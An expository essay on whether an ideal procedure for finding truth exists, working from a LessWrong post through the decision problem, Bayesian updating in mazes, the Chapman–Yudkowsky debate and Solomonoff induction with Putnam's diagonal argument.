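# Is there an ideal procedure for finding out what is true, and what follows if there is not?

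## What would count as an ideal procedure for finding out what is true?

An *ideal procedure* here means a single method, stated in advance, that reaches the right answer (or the best-supported belief) on every question in its scope. Philosophers have long asked whether such a method could replace the mix people use now, which includes measuring, calculating, asking someone who knows, and trial and error. Mathematicians took up the question more recently. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief, describes what a perfectly rational thinker would believe. The theory of computation works out which questions a machine can settle by following fixed rules. Both fields have proposed candidates for an ideal procedure, and the theory of computation has also proved that some of what people hoped for cannot exist.

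### A worry about training

In a post of a few lines on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence, the user quila (2023) expressed worry that there might be no ideal procedure for working out what is true. The post is part of a running page of informal notes that opened on 22 December 2023, so it was written on or after that date.

quila reasoned that if there is no ideal procedure, some tasks, or perhaps all of them, can be solved only by training or some other search that involves checking. Training is how engineers build most current AI systems. They start with a program that contains many adjustable numbers, run it on examples, measure its errors, and adjust the numbers to reduce the errors, repeating this until the program does well. Nobody works out beforehand what the numbers should be. If a solution can be found only by such a search, quila argued,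 there is no "reason" why it is what it is, and it is a sort of mathematical coincidence. If there is an ideal procedure, some other program can deduce the solution in a more "principled" way. quila allowed that this program might be slower than training, and admitted in a footnote to the post to not knowing exactly what "principled" means.

The worry rests on two observations: training succeeds, and nobody yet knows of an ideal procedure. quila calls the result "a mere possibility" and disclaims any positive argument, which seems about right. Training's success at a task shows that training is enough for it, but doesn't show whether another method would also work. The lack of a known alternative is evidence only to the extent that people have looked for one. The post has only one sentence on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives, saying that it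 does not by itself tell anyone how to solve a maze. One commenter replied that training and principled methods may not be fundamentally different, because people may simply not understand yet why deep learning (the training of large layered networks) works. In Imbue's *learning mechanics*, a conversation about the theory of such networks, Daniel Kunin does describe the field's history as mostly trial and error.

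The worry is also practical, because some people hope to make advanced AI safe by building the ideal procedure and using it as an oracle (a system that only answers questions). That plan can work only if the procedure exists.

### Training is a procedure too

Taken literally, the post's contrast between training and a method that can be stated does not hold up, because training is itself a procedure. A programmer can write it down before seeing any examples, and a machine can follow it without help. The same is true of trying every candidate in order and checking each one. So if only training solves some task, a method that can be stated does solve it.

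Still, deriving an answer differs from finding one by trial, as a school equation shows. For x² + 3x − 154 = 0, the usual formula gives x = (−3 ± √625) / 2, which is 11 or −14. Each step follows from the one before, and anyone who follows the derivation also knows that there are no other solutions. Someone who has forgotten the formula can try 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, until 11 makes the left-hand side zero. This is *search-and-check*, which means generating candidate answers and testing each, with no prior argument that picks out the right one. The searcher is as certain as the algebraist that 11 is a solution, but has no account of why the answer should be 11 and has missed −14.

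Even here, deduction and search are not fully separate, because the traditional way to extract √625 by hand is to guess each digit and check whether it is too large before going on to the next.

Two properties seem to capture what quila meant by "principled". The first is that someone can argue, before seeing any output, that the method will arrive at the right answer. The second is that the method needs a feasible amount of time and computing power. Exhaustive search often has the first property, since it will reach a solution if one is on the list and the check is sound, but it can take too long. A lock with six digits takes at most a million tries, while a lock with thirty digits, at a billion tries a second, takes up to thirty trillion years. Training is in roughly the opposite position. Companies can run it, but they have little argument beforehand that it will give right answers on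 a task nobody has tried. For any practical purpose, an ideal procedure would be a method that has the justification and that somebody could actually run.

### The hope of calculating the truth

In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for something close to an ideal procedure. He imagined a symbolic language so exact that all valid reasoning would become calculation. Two philosophers who disagreed would calculate instead of arguing, as two accountants do over a disputed sum. Leibniz never completed the language.

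In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed a narrower and much more precise version of this question, the *decision problem*. They asked for a method for deciding whether any given statement in first-order logic, a formal language built from words such as "not", "and", "every" and "some", is valid, meaning true whatever its terms refer to. "If every raven is black and this is a raven, then this is black" is valid because it stays true with any other words in place of "raven" and "black". A theorem follows from a finite list of axioms exactly when "if these axioms, then this theorem" is valid, so a solution would have reduced much of mathematics to clerical work.

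A *program* is a finite list of instructions so definite that a clerk with a pencil and enough paper could carry them out without using any judgement. In mathematics, a *function* pairs each input with an output, even if there is no method for working out the output from the input. A function is *computable* if some program, given any input, always finishes and delivers the matching output. A *proof* is a finite series of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. A program can therefore check a proof line by line, even one that took mathematicians a century to find.

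Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed independently in 1936 that the decision problem has no solution. The main idea is easiest to see in the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. If someone had written a program H that always answered this correctly, they could use it to write another program, D. Given the text of any program P, D runs H to check whether P would finish when given its own text. If H outputs "finishes", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops at once. When D is run on its own text, it finishes only if H has output "runs for ever", and it runs for ever only if H has output "finishes". H is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write H.

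To get from programs back to logic, one can mechanically translate any program and input into a logical statement that is valid exactly when the program finishes. A method for deciding validity would therefore do H's job, which is impossible. A similar translation into statements about whole numbers shows that no program decides the truth of every statement of arithmetic. These limits apply both to Turing's imaginary machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, and to Church's quite different formalism, because the two compute exactly the same functions. According to the Church–Turing thesis, these are all the functions a person could calculate by rote. The thesis is not a theorem, because "by rote" is not a mathematical notion, but most mathematicians accept it.

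Search-and-check can confirm every valid statement of first-order logic. Each has a proof, so a program can list all possible proofs in order of length, check each, and stop when it finds one for the statement at hand. If the statement is not valid, the search may go on for ever, and failure to find a proof so far does not show that there is none. Church and Turing showed that no method can recognise every valid statement and also every invalid one.

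Letting the program output "undecidable" in awkward cases does not save the hope. If there is no condition on when it may do so, a program that outputs "undecidable" every time would pass. If it may do so only when the axioms neither prove nor refute the statement, it has to sort statements into provable, refutable and neither, and a program that could do that for any axioms would solve the decision problem.

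The 1936 proofs concern methods meant to answer infinitely many questions. They show that no single method answers all of them, but they do not identify any particular question as unanswerable. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, though it can be hard to know which.

### Four ambiguities

A defender of the ideal procedure might fairly reply that nobody sensible wanted a machine for deciding all of mathematics. But the post does not specify four things about the procedure it has in mind, and the answer to its question depends on each of them.

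One question is whether the ideal is a method at all, or only a *standard of correctness*, a rule that fixes which answer or belief is right without providing a way to find it. For example, every computer program either finishes or runs forever, so there is always a right answer about whether it finishes, but no method finds that answer for every program. Much of what philosophers describe as ideal rationality is a standard in this sense. *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, a defence of the study of perfectly rational believers, treats an epistemic rule as a function that pairs evidence with states of belief. A philosopher can state such a rule completely without explaining how to follow it.

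Another limitation is computing power. The norms that ideal epistemologists discuss include updating beliefs instantly, holding infinitely precise degrees of belief, and *logical omniscience*, which means already knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. No human does any of this. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* argues that the norms still apply to humans. On this view, ideal and everyday evaluations rank states of belief in the same order and differ only in which of the thinker's limitations they hold fixed. The paper compares this to returning library books. A borrower ought to return her books by six o'clock. Given that it is twenty to six and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the same library rules.

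That account explains well how the two kinds of "ought" fit together, but it is of limited help to someone who wants a procedure. The paper warns that moving closer to the ideal is not always an improvement, so resembling an ideal is not enough to justify a method. The limitations it considers are also human ones, such as memory and processing speed, while the 1936 result applies to every machine. A reasoner that could report, for any statement, whether it follows from a given set of beliefs would have solved the decision problem, and no finite amount of extra memory or speed makes that possible. An imaginary computer that could complete infinitely many steps is different, because it could run any program through all its steps and see whether it stops. "Unlimited computing" can mean either any finite amount of computing or infinitely many completed steps, and a candidate that works only in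 the second sense is a standard of correctness rather than a procedure.

Scope matters too, and quila wavers between a procedure for any task and, in brackets, one for some portion of them. An ideal procedure clearly exists for certain kinds of question. Long division always settles whether one whole number divides another. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave a method that decides every statement about whole numbers that involves addition but no multiplication of one unknown by another. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such method needs, in the worst cases, a number of steps that grows as an exponential of an exponential of the statement's length. The post considers the more alarming possibility that training is the only way to answer some kinds of question. This doesn't follow from the lack of a procedure that covers everything, which implies only that some kinds of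 question lack an ideal procedure.

An ideal procedure also needs a goal. Believing every truth is too difficult, and *Why Ideal Epistemology?* argues that the demand also defeats itself. Suppose a thinker is uncertain of some truth. It is then also true that she is uncertain of it. If she comes to believe both truths, she is no longer uncertain, so the second belief is now false. Most ideal epistemologists instead ask thinkers to believe what the evidence best supports, which can be false through no fault of the believer.

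A weaker aim is to do as well as any rival method. To be achievable, this has to mean comparing totals over a long run of questions. The rivals include one method that always answers "yes" and another that always answers "no", and one of them is right on any yes-or-no question. A method that matched every rival on every question would therefore always have to be right, which is impossible for the whole of arithmetic. Which rivals count and how large a shortfall is acceptable must also be specified beforehand.

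## Why does Bayesian updating not tell you how to solve a maze?

*Bayesian updating*, which means revising beliefs using Bayes' theorem, is probably the best-known candidate for an ideal procedure. quila's post dismissed it with the remark about the maze. The remark is correct, but the reason depends on whether the person in the maze has a map.

### The theorem and the case for obeying it

For a hypothesis H and some evidence E, the theorem is:

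P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of H before you see the evidence. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true, and P(E) is how probable the evidence was overall. The left-hand side is the new probability of H.

Suppose a walker without a map comes to a junction with three corridors and knows that exactly one leads out. She has no reason to prefer any, so she gives each a probability of 1/3. Then she feels a draught from the left-hand corridor. She reckons that a corridor leading out has a draught 60 per cent of the time, and that a dead end has one 15 per cent of the time. The probability of a draught from the left-hand corridor was therefore 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.3, and the probability that this corridor leads out rises to 0.2 / 0.3, or 2/3. The other two fall to 1/6 each.

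The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same rule in two steps that are easier to picture. The thinker sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1.

One traditional argument that degrees of belief should obey this arithmetic is about betting. Suppose someone is 75 per cent confident that a claim is true and 30 per cent confident that it is false, which adds up to more than 100 per cent. If her confidence sets the prices she will pay, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so she spends $105 to get $100. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

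People who dislike gambling might refuse the tickets, and losing money seems the wrong kind of reason for changing a belief. A newer argument uses accuracy instead. The score for each degree of belief is the square of its distance from the truth, where true counts as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Beliefs of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation have a total score of 0.1525 if the claim is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Beliefs of 0.725 and 0.275, which do add up to 1, score 0.15125 and 1.05125, so they are more accurate in both cases. For any beliefs that break the rules of probability, some alternative is more accurate in every case.

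Both arguments extend to updating. Richard Pettigrew recounts in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) how David Lewis showed that people who plan to update in any way other than by Bayes' theorem will accept bets, some before the evidence and some after, that together are sure to lose. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed that a thinker who judges by her own prior will expect updating by the theorem to be the most accurate plan.

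These are good arguments, and many philosophers accept them. But they concern whether a person's beliefs are consistent with each other, at one time and over time. They would count equally in favour of someone who worked out her probabilities carefully and someone who got the same numbers by luck.

### With the map in hand

If the walker instead has an accurate map, the route to the exit follows logically from it, as a theorem follows from axioms. The rules of probability assign a probability of 1 to every logical truth, because it holds in every possibility, and to whatever follows from a certainty. So if she is certain of the map, she must already be certain of the route. This is logical omniscience again, and it leaves her nothing to update on. She has all the evidence she needs but still has to work out the route.

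Einstein similarly became more confident of general relativity in 1915, when he calculated that it implied a known shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Newton's theory does not account for this shift. Einstein made no new observation, so a strict reading of the updating rule does not allow his confidence to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this *problem of old evidence* as a challenge to the rule, since Einstein was surely right to be more confident.

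The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed one repair in 1967, which Pettigrew develops. It counts a possibility as open until the thinker has ruled it out by looking or reasoning. A student halfway through checking a logical formula can then reasonably be unsure of it, and someone with a map in front of her can be unsure of the route. The betting and accuracy arguments still work, but they now show only that a thinker must be consistent with what she has ruled out so far.

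Suppose we apply the repair to a maze whose route involves three left-or-right choices. That makes eight candidate routes, and exactly one reaches the exit. The walker gives each a probability of 1/8. She traces one on the map and hits a wall, so she sets its probability to zero and the other seven rise to 1/7. After four failures, the remaining four stand at 1/4. Her fifth attempt reaches the exit, and its probability rises to 1. At every stage, the probability of each remaining candidate is 1 divided by the number of candidates left. She would have traced the same routes in the same order if she had kept no probabilities and simply crossed out failures, so the repaired method is search-and-check with some bookkeeping added.

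A defender of Bayes could object that a sensible walker would not start with equal probabilities, because routes that head towards the exit are perhaps likelier to get there. One blocked passage can also eliminate every route that begins with it. Both points help, but the hunch about direction comes from experience with mazes, and a designer who wanted to mislead people could make it useless. Tracing the most probable route first isn't part of the theorem either. And someone still has to reason about the map to notice which routes a blocked passage eliminates. Pettigrew's theory covers what to believe after such reasoning, and he explicitly leaves open how the reasoning itself goes.

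A far better method, *breadth-first search*, uses no probabilities. Suppose a maze has nine cells, lettered A to I in three rows of three, with the start at A and the exit at I. Its open passages are A–B, A–D, B–C, B–E, D–G, E–F, F–I and G–H. The search lists the start, then every cell that joins directly onto it, then every new cell that joins onto one of those, and so on, recording which cell led to each new one.

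| Steps from A | Cells reached for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | B and D (both from A) |
| 2 | C and E (from B), G (from D) |
| 3 | F (from E), H (from G) |
| 4 | I (from F) |

Reading the notes backwards from I gives F, E, B, A, so the route is A–B–E–F–I.

A simple proof shows that this always works. Every reachable cell other than the start connects to a cell one step nearer the start. So if one row of the table is complete, the next is too, and the first row is complete because it contains only the start. The exit therefore appears in the row for its true distance, and no route is shorter than the one traced back from it. If a row is empty before the exit has appeared, the exit can't be reached. Loops don't cause problems, because the method never writes down a cell twice.

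Breadth-first search is also quick. A walker who makes thirty two-way choices has 2^30 possible sequences of turns, or about 1.07 billion. A maze of 30 by 30 cells has only 900 cells, so many of those routes must pass through the same cells. Breadth-first search saves time because once it has found the shortest way to a cell, it can ignore every other way of getting there. At a million routes a second, trying every route would take about eighteen minutes with thirty choices and about 36,500 years with sixty. In a maze of 60 by 60 cells, breadth-first search has to record at most 3,600 cells.

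Each line of the table in breadth-first search is a small deduction, such as "B is one step away and joins onto E, so E is at most two steps away", and the finished table amounts to a proof that the route is right. Despite its name, the method is not search-and-check, because it never proposes a complete route and tests it. For mapped mazes, it is justified in advance and feasible to run, so it is "principled" in both senses.

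### Without the map

Updating is useful in the unmapped maze, where the draught raised the probability of the left-hand corridor from 1/3 to 2/3. But the walker also needs a way to decide where to walk, which updating does not provide.

Suppose the left-hand corridor takes 30 minutes to walk and the middle and right-hand ones take 5 minutes each, and that she has to come back to the junction whenever she reaches a dead end. Her probabilities stay as they were. She could try the corridors in several orders:

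| Order | Expected time to get out | Chance of getting out within 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Left, middle, right | 43⅓ minutes | 2/3 |
| Middle, left, right | 40 minutes | 5/6 |
| Middle, right, left | 36⅔ minutes | 1/3 |

If she wants to minimise the expected time, she should leave the most probable corridor until last, because the other two take so little time to rule out. If her torch will run out in 45 minutes, that is the worst of the three orders, and she should try the middle corridor and then the left. If all the corridors were equally long, she should start with the left. The draught and Bayes' theorem are the same in all these cases. The best order changes because the lengths of the corridors or her goal change, and neither appears in the theorem.

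Decision theory combines probabilities with a measure of how good each outcome is, and recommends the action with the best average result. It also covers when to look for more information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that thinkers who update by the theorem never expect free information to make their later decisions worse, so information is worth paying for whenever the expected improvement exceeds the price. Pettigrew applies the same test to reasoning, although deciding how long to think raises further difficulties.

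The full Bayesian answer to the maze is to update, work out the expected result of every possible plan, and follow the best one. This fixes a right answer, given the walker's prior and her goals, but that answer is hard to find. Ten corridors can be tried in 3,628,800 orders. If the corridors branch, a plan has to specify what to do after each thing she might find along the way, and the number of plans quickly becomes unmanageable. The number of hypotheses grows even faster. A grid of 30 by 30 cells has 1,740 places where a wall may or may not stand, so there are 2^1,740 possible layouts, a 524-digit number and too many for anyone to write down a probability for each.

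Updating also works only with the hypotheses the walker started with. She assumed that exactly one corridor led out. Suppose she walks all three and finds only dead ends, because the exit is a hatch in the ceiling. Her evidence has a probability of zero on every hypothesis she had, so applying the theorem would mean dividing by zero, and the theorem gives her no way to come up with the hatch as a new hypothesis.

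### Probabilities that are hard to compute

Even after somebody has supplied the hypotheses and the prior, the arithmetic is not routine in general, though it is for a junction with three corridors. Computer scientists have proved this for *Bayesian networks*, the standard way of writing down a large set of connected uncertainties. A Bayesian network is a diagram with one point for each uncertain quantity and arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it directly. Every point has a small table of probabilities. Thirty yes-or-no quantities, each depending on at most two others, need at most 120 numbers, whereas a list of all their combinations would have over a billion entries. *Inference* in such a network means calculating the probability of one quantity given the observed values of others.

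In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for solving everything in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

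The proof works by turning a well-known puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on", and the task is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. In the network, each switch becomes the toss of a fair coin, each condition gets its own point, and further points combine these into a final one, which comes out "yes" when every condition holds. The probability of "yes" is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always calculate that probability quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Since the puzzle is NP-hard, calculating the probability is NP-hard too.

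Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating these probabilities to within any fixed error smaller than one half is NP-hard. Always answering "one half" guarantees an error of at most one half. So unless NP problems are easier than most experts think, no quick method can guarantee to beat that answer by a fixed margin on every network.

Mazes raise the same problem. If each passage in a maze is open or blocked independently, with known probabilities, the chance that an open route connects two given points is well defined. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that calculating this chance is, for networks in general, at least as hard as any problem in NP. A walker who could find a route in seconds with a map may be unable to work out how likely it is that one exists when given only the probabilities for each passage.

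These results concern the worst cases. Quick exact methods exist for networks in which at most one path joins any two points, and people use Bayesian software successfully every day. But the results rule out the simplest hope, that choosing the prior is the only difficulty and a computer can always do the rest.

### The law and the walker

The best reply on behalf of Bayes is that it was never meant as a method for getting through mazes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, makes this reply in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), with mazes as his main example. Every maze that has a way through has a shortest way through, even if nobody knows which it is. It would be silly to tell someone at a junction to "just choose" the branch on the shortest path, but also silly to conclude that there is no such thing as distance.

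Yudkowsky goes further and describes a walker who would be wise to leave the shortest path on purpose. She is following the left-hand rule, which means keeping one hand on the left-hand wall as she walks. The rule will get her out of any maze in which connected walls link the start to the exit, and she doesn't need to remember where she has been. The maze's owner truthfully tells her that the next right turn is on the shortest path. She should probably ignore him, because if she lets go of the wall to take that turn, she may end up circling a separate island of walls forever. Yudkowsky argues that people get confused when they mix up the shortness of a path with a recipe's tendency to produce short paths.

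He thinks that Bayes' theorem resembles the shortest path. He also compares it to the Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine that nobody can build, which sets the upper limit on the efficiency of any real engine. An engineer who knows the limit can ask where her own engine is losing heat. Similarly, no other way of revising a belief has a better expected score than Bayes' theorem. The walker who feels the draught and moves to 2/3 expects a squared error of about 0.22 for that belief. If she overreacted and moved to 0.9, her expected error, judged by the same prior and the same evidence, would be about 0.28. This holds whatever method she used to reach the number.

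This seems right, and it answers anyone who thinks the maze refutes Bayes' theorem. But Yudkowsky is defending Bayesian updating as a standard of correctness, and someone who wants an ideal procedure needs more than that. In the mapped maze, the standard only requires the walker to be certain of the right route. She meets it equally well whether she used breadth-first search or traced a billion routes one at a time. To prefer one method to the other, she needs a standard that considers how much work each takes. Yudkowsky suspects that there are also laws about the best way to choose recipes, but doesn't claim to know what they are.

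### Chapman's case against a master method

Yudkowsky was answering David Chapman, a former artificial intelligence researcher who writes the website Meaningness. Chapman agrees that Bayesian methods are valuable when they fit the problem, but he objects that the problem they solve is a small part of thinking well. In his essay *Thinking about thinking* (2013), he points out that nobody can apply the theorem before deciding what the hypotheses are, what will count as evidence and which actions are available. For example, someone looking for the cause of manic depression could hypothesize, for each grain of sand in the universe, that this grain is the sole cause. Sensible people never consider these hypotheses because they have background understanding that the theorem does not supply. Chapman thinks that finding a good way to set up a problem is often most of the work, and that the rest is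 easy, "just arithmetic". He overstates how easy the rest is, given what Cooper and Dagum and Luby proved. Later in the same essay he says that the computation would have overwhelmed a Bayesian version of some programs he wrote.

Chapman's best example comes from his own research. A robot has to stack a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one, and it can move only one block at a time. If it starts by putting red on green, it can't then move the green block onto the blue one, because the red one is on top, so it has to plan ahead. Chapman wrote a program that built up such plans gradually, adding a rule about which action must come first whenever it found that one was needed. He proved that the program would find a plan whenever one existed and that its plans would work. The proof relied on mathematical logic, and neither it nor the program used probabilities. He calls this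 a problem that "Bayes won't help with at all".

Chapman is right that Bayes is no use here, because, as in the mapped maze, everything relevant is already known and the solver has to work out what follows. He tells the story to show how little of rationality is Bayesian, but it also shows that a problem can have a provably correct general method when Bayes is no use. Chapman reports proving that this kind of planning is NP-complete, so his planner could not be quick in every case unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. He and a colleague, Phil Agre, concluded that researchers had set up the problem wrongly, because people mostly look at what is in front of them and decide as they go.

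Chapman's *Probability theory does not extend logic* makes a further argument that does not depend on computing power. It argues that probability theory cannot by itself express relations between things, because it can assign a number to a complete statement but cannot represent the statement's internal structure. Breadth-first search, for example, relies on the principle that, for any two cells, if you can reach one and it joins onto the other, then you can reach the other. This is a general statement about pairs of cells, so it belongs to the logic of "every" and "some" from the decision problem. The limitation matters less in any particular maze, since you could write a separate statement for each pair of neighbouring cells and assign probabilities to those. But you would lose the general principle, which is the part that carries over to the next maze.

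Neither Chapman nor Yudkowsky thinks that Bayes' theorem is a recipe for getting through mazes. In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, Chapman makes the wider claim that there is no master method of rationality and no fixed criterion for what counts as rational. Yudkowsky quotes him suggesting that their real disagreement may be over whether an ideal that nobody could reach, even in principle, is worth having.

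*Against strong bayesianism*, another essay from the same community, suggests that the Bayesian ideal may mislead people because it is so easy to prove things about. A table listing the best turn in every cell of every possible maze could mislead them in a similar way. The table would be too big to build, though it would be a perfect guide and mathematicians could prove things about it. Looking up an entry also involves no thinking, so studying the table might teach you very little about how anyone solves a maze.

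Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for a maze that has been mapped. If the goal is to find the shortest route, the criterion is fixed and doesn't depend on anyone's point of view, and breadth-first search meets it exactly. Chapman's argument is stronger when nobody knows what the possibilities are, which is the case in most scientific research. But his conclusion that there is no general method is a judgement from experience, and he offers no proof.

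The maze therefore shows that Bayes' theorem is incomplete as a procedure, but this is not enough to justify quila's worry. It gives no support to the idea that people can solve mazes only by training something on examples or by trying routes until one works. Breadth-first search is a counterexample when there is a map, and some methods are proven to work without one. A walker who marks each passage as she enters and leaves it, always prefers an unmarked passage, and turns back when none is left will get out of any finite maze that has an exit she can reach, and will never walk the same passage more than twice. She may take much longer than she would on the shortest path, but without a map no method can avoid this in every maze, because two corridors can look identical when only one leads out.

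All these guarantees depend on the problem being a maze, with cells, passages and an exit that the solver will recognise. A procedure for every question would have to start with no information about the kind of problem. To be Bayesian, it would also need a complete list of hypotheses, with a prior for each. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a list in the 1960s.

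## Is Solomonoff induction the ideal procedure?

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a method of prediction that comes with its own list of hypotheses, broad enough for almost any subject, and a prior for each. Some supporters of the method, now called *Solomonoff induction*, think it solves the problem of induction, which is how past observations can justify any belief about future ones. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026), a critical survey, concludes nearly the opposite, that no method of prediction can be universal. Both sides accept the same theorems, so they mostly disagree about what would count as success.

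### A weighted mixture of programs

A computer can store any record of observations as a string of 0s and 1s, or bits, so Solomonoff treated predicting the next bit as the basic task. A *predictor* is a rule that takes the bits so far and gives a probability that the next one is 1.

Suppose three predictors are available. The first always predicts 1, the second predicts that 1s and 0s will alternate, starting with 1, and the third treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin. Someone who doesn't know which to trust can give them weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and use the weighted average of their probabilities. After each bit she updates the weights by Bayes' theorem, treating each predictor as a hypothesis. If the bits do alternate, the first few steps go as follows:

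| Bits so far | Weight of "always 1" | Weight of "alternate" | Weight of "fair coin" | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 101 | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 |

A common way to score predictors is *log loss*. A predictor that gave probability p to the bit that came up loses −log₂ p bits, so it loses 1 bit if p was 1/2, 2 bits if p was 1/4, and nothing if p was 1. On this sequence, the alternating predictor loses nothing, while the mixture loses about 1.7 bits over the first three steps and will never lose more than 2 in total.

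The limit of 2 comes from the alternating predictor's starting weight, because −log₂(1/4) = 2. To see why, write w(i) for the starting weight of predictor i and μᵢ(x) for the probability it gives to a whole sequence x. The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

No term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(i)μᵢ(x) for every i. A predictor's total log loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the whole sequence, so taking logarithms gives

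total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of predictor i + (−log₂ w(i)).

This holds for every sequence, whatever produced it. A predictor with a starting weight of 2^-20, or about one in a million, can beat the mixture by at most 20 bits over the whole sequence, however long it is. If that predictor is always certain and always right, the mixture can give the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, since each time adds at least 1 bit to the mixture's loss.

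Solomonoff's idea was to mix over everything a computer could generate. Imagine feeding a universal machine with coin tosses in place of a program. The chance that 20 tosses happen to spell out one particular 20-bit program is 2^-20, and each further bit of length halves it. Let M(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Then

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

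where a program counts only up to the last bit the machine needs to read before it has printed x. The predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Short programs get the most weight, which is why people often connect the method with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Some such decline is unavoidable with an infinite list, because the weights can add up to 1 only if they eventually become tiny.

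Suppose a computable rule generates the data, meaning that some program could calculate the chance of each next bit. Then, with probability 1, Solomonoff induction's predictions converge to the true chances. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces the method's importance to Solomonoff's 1978 proof that its total error stays finite. The convergence is also fast. According to Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), if a forecaster who knew the rule would make E errors, the method's expected number of errors is E plus an amount that grows only like the square root of E.

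The bound on log loss does not assume that the world follows a computable rule. The world may not follow one, and Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The bound compares the mixture with rival predictors, and any rival that a person could actually use is presumably computable. So the method appears to achieve the weaker aim of doing about as well as any computable predictor over a long run, with a permitted shortfall of roughly the length of that predictor's program.

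Solomonoff induction is also a search-and-check method, on an infinite scale. For programs that print a definite sequence, updating means running every program and eliminating those whose output disagrees with the data. quila wanted a principled way to deduce solutions, and this method does not deduce the right program. However, there is an argument, available before the search begins, that it would work if someone could carry it out.

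### Putnam's argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that nobody can carry out such a search in full. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to develop a formal logic of induction. Putnam thought such a logic should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, but he showed that no method can meet both requirements.

A modern version of the proof uses any computable predictor to build a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, the predictor is run on the bits so far, and the next bit is whichever one it gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. Since the predictor is a program, this routine is a program too, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor gives each bit in the sequence a probability of 1/2 or less, so it never converges on the sequence, and its log loss is at least 1 bit at every step.

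For example, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2) of being 1. We can build a sequence that defeats this rule by always choosing the bit it makes less probable, or 0 if there is a tie. The rule starts with a tie, so the first bit is 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/3, so the second bit is 1, which produces another tie. Continuing gives 010101…, which is an easy pattern to spot, but the rule never predicts it better than a coin toss.

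If a programmer added a component that looks for alternating bits, the improved predictor would still be a program, and the same construction would produce a different computable sequence that it fails to predict. Turing used essentially the same argument against H, the program that was supposed to work out whether other programs finish.

Mixing over all computable predictors meets Putnam's first condition, so it must fail the second. The mixture requires a list of these predictors, but some programs work for a while and then go into an endless loop when asked for a probability. Leaving those programs off the list would require solving the halting problem. Philosophers are still studying how much a computable logic of induction can do, as in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026).

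Putnam's argument also undermines the claim that the mixture does about as well as any possible rival. The reason for comparing the mixture only with computable predictors was that only they count as possible methods. Sterkenburg points out that the mixture is not computable, so by that standard it is not a possible method either.

### Asking for less than computability

Solomonoff knew that a mixture over all computable predictors was not computable, and his 1964 paper contained other versions. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, gave the approach a rigorous form. Sterkenburg presents this form as an attempt to escape Putnam's argument.

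Solomonoff induction keeps the programs that get stuck. Nobody has to check which programs will keep producing output, so a computer can list all the candidates. If a program may stop producing output, the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that nothing more appears.

M(x) is a probability of this looser kind, which a program can approximate from below. The approximating program runs all programs side by side, giving each a little more time in turn. Whenever one of them prints x, the approximating program adds 2^(−length) to its estimate, where length is the length of the program that printed x. The estimate never falls, and it gets as close to M(x) as you like. Mathematicians call a quantity that can be approximated this way *lower semicomputable*. A mixture of all the lower semicomputable candidates is also lower semicomputable,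 so it belongs to the class it covers, which was impossible for a mixture of all the computable predictors.

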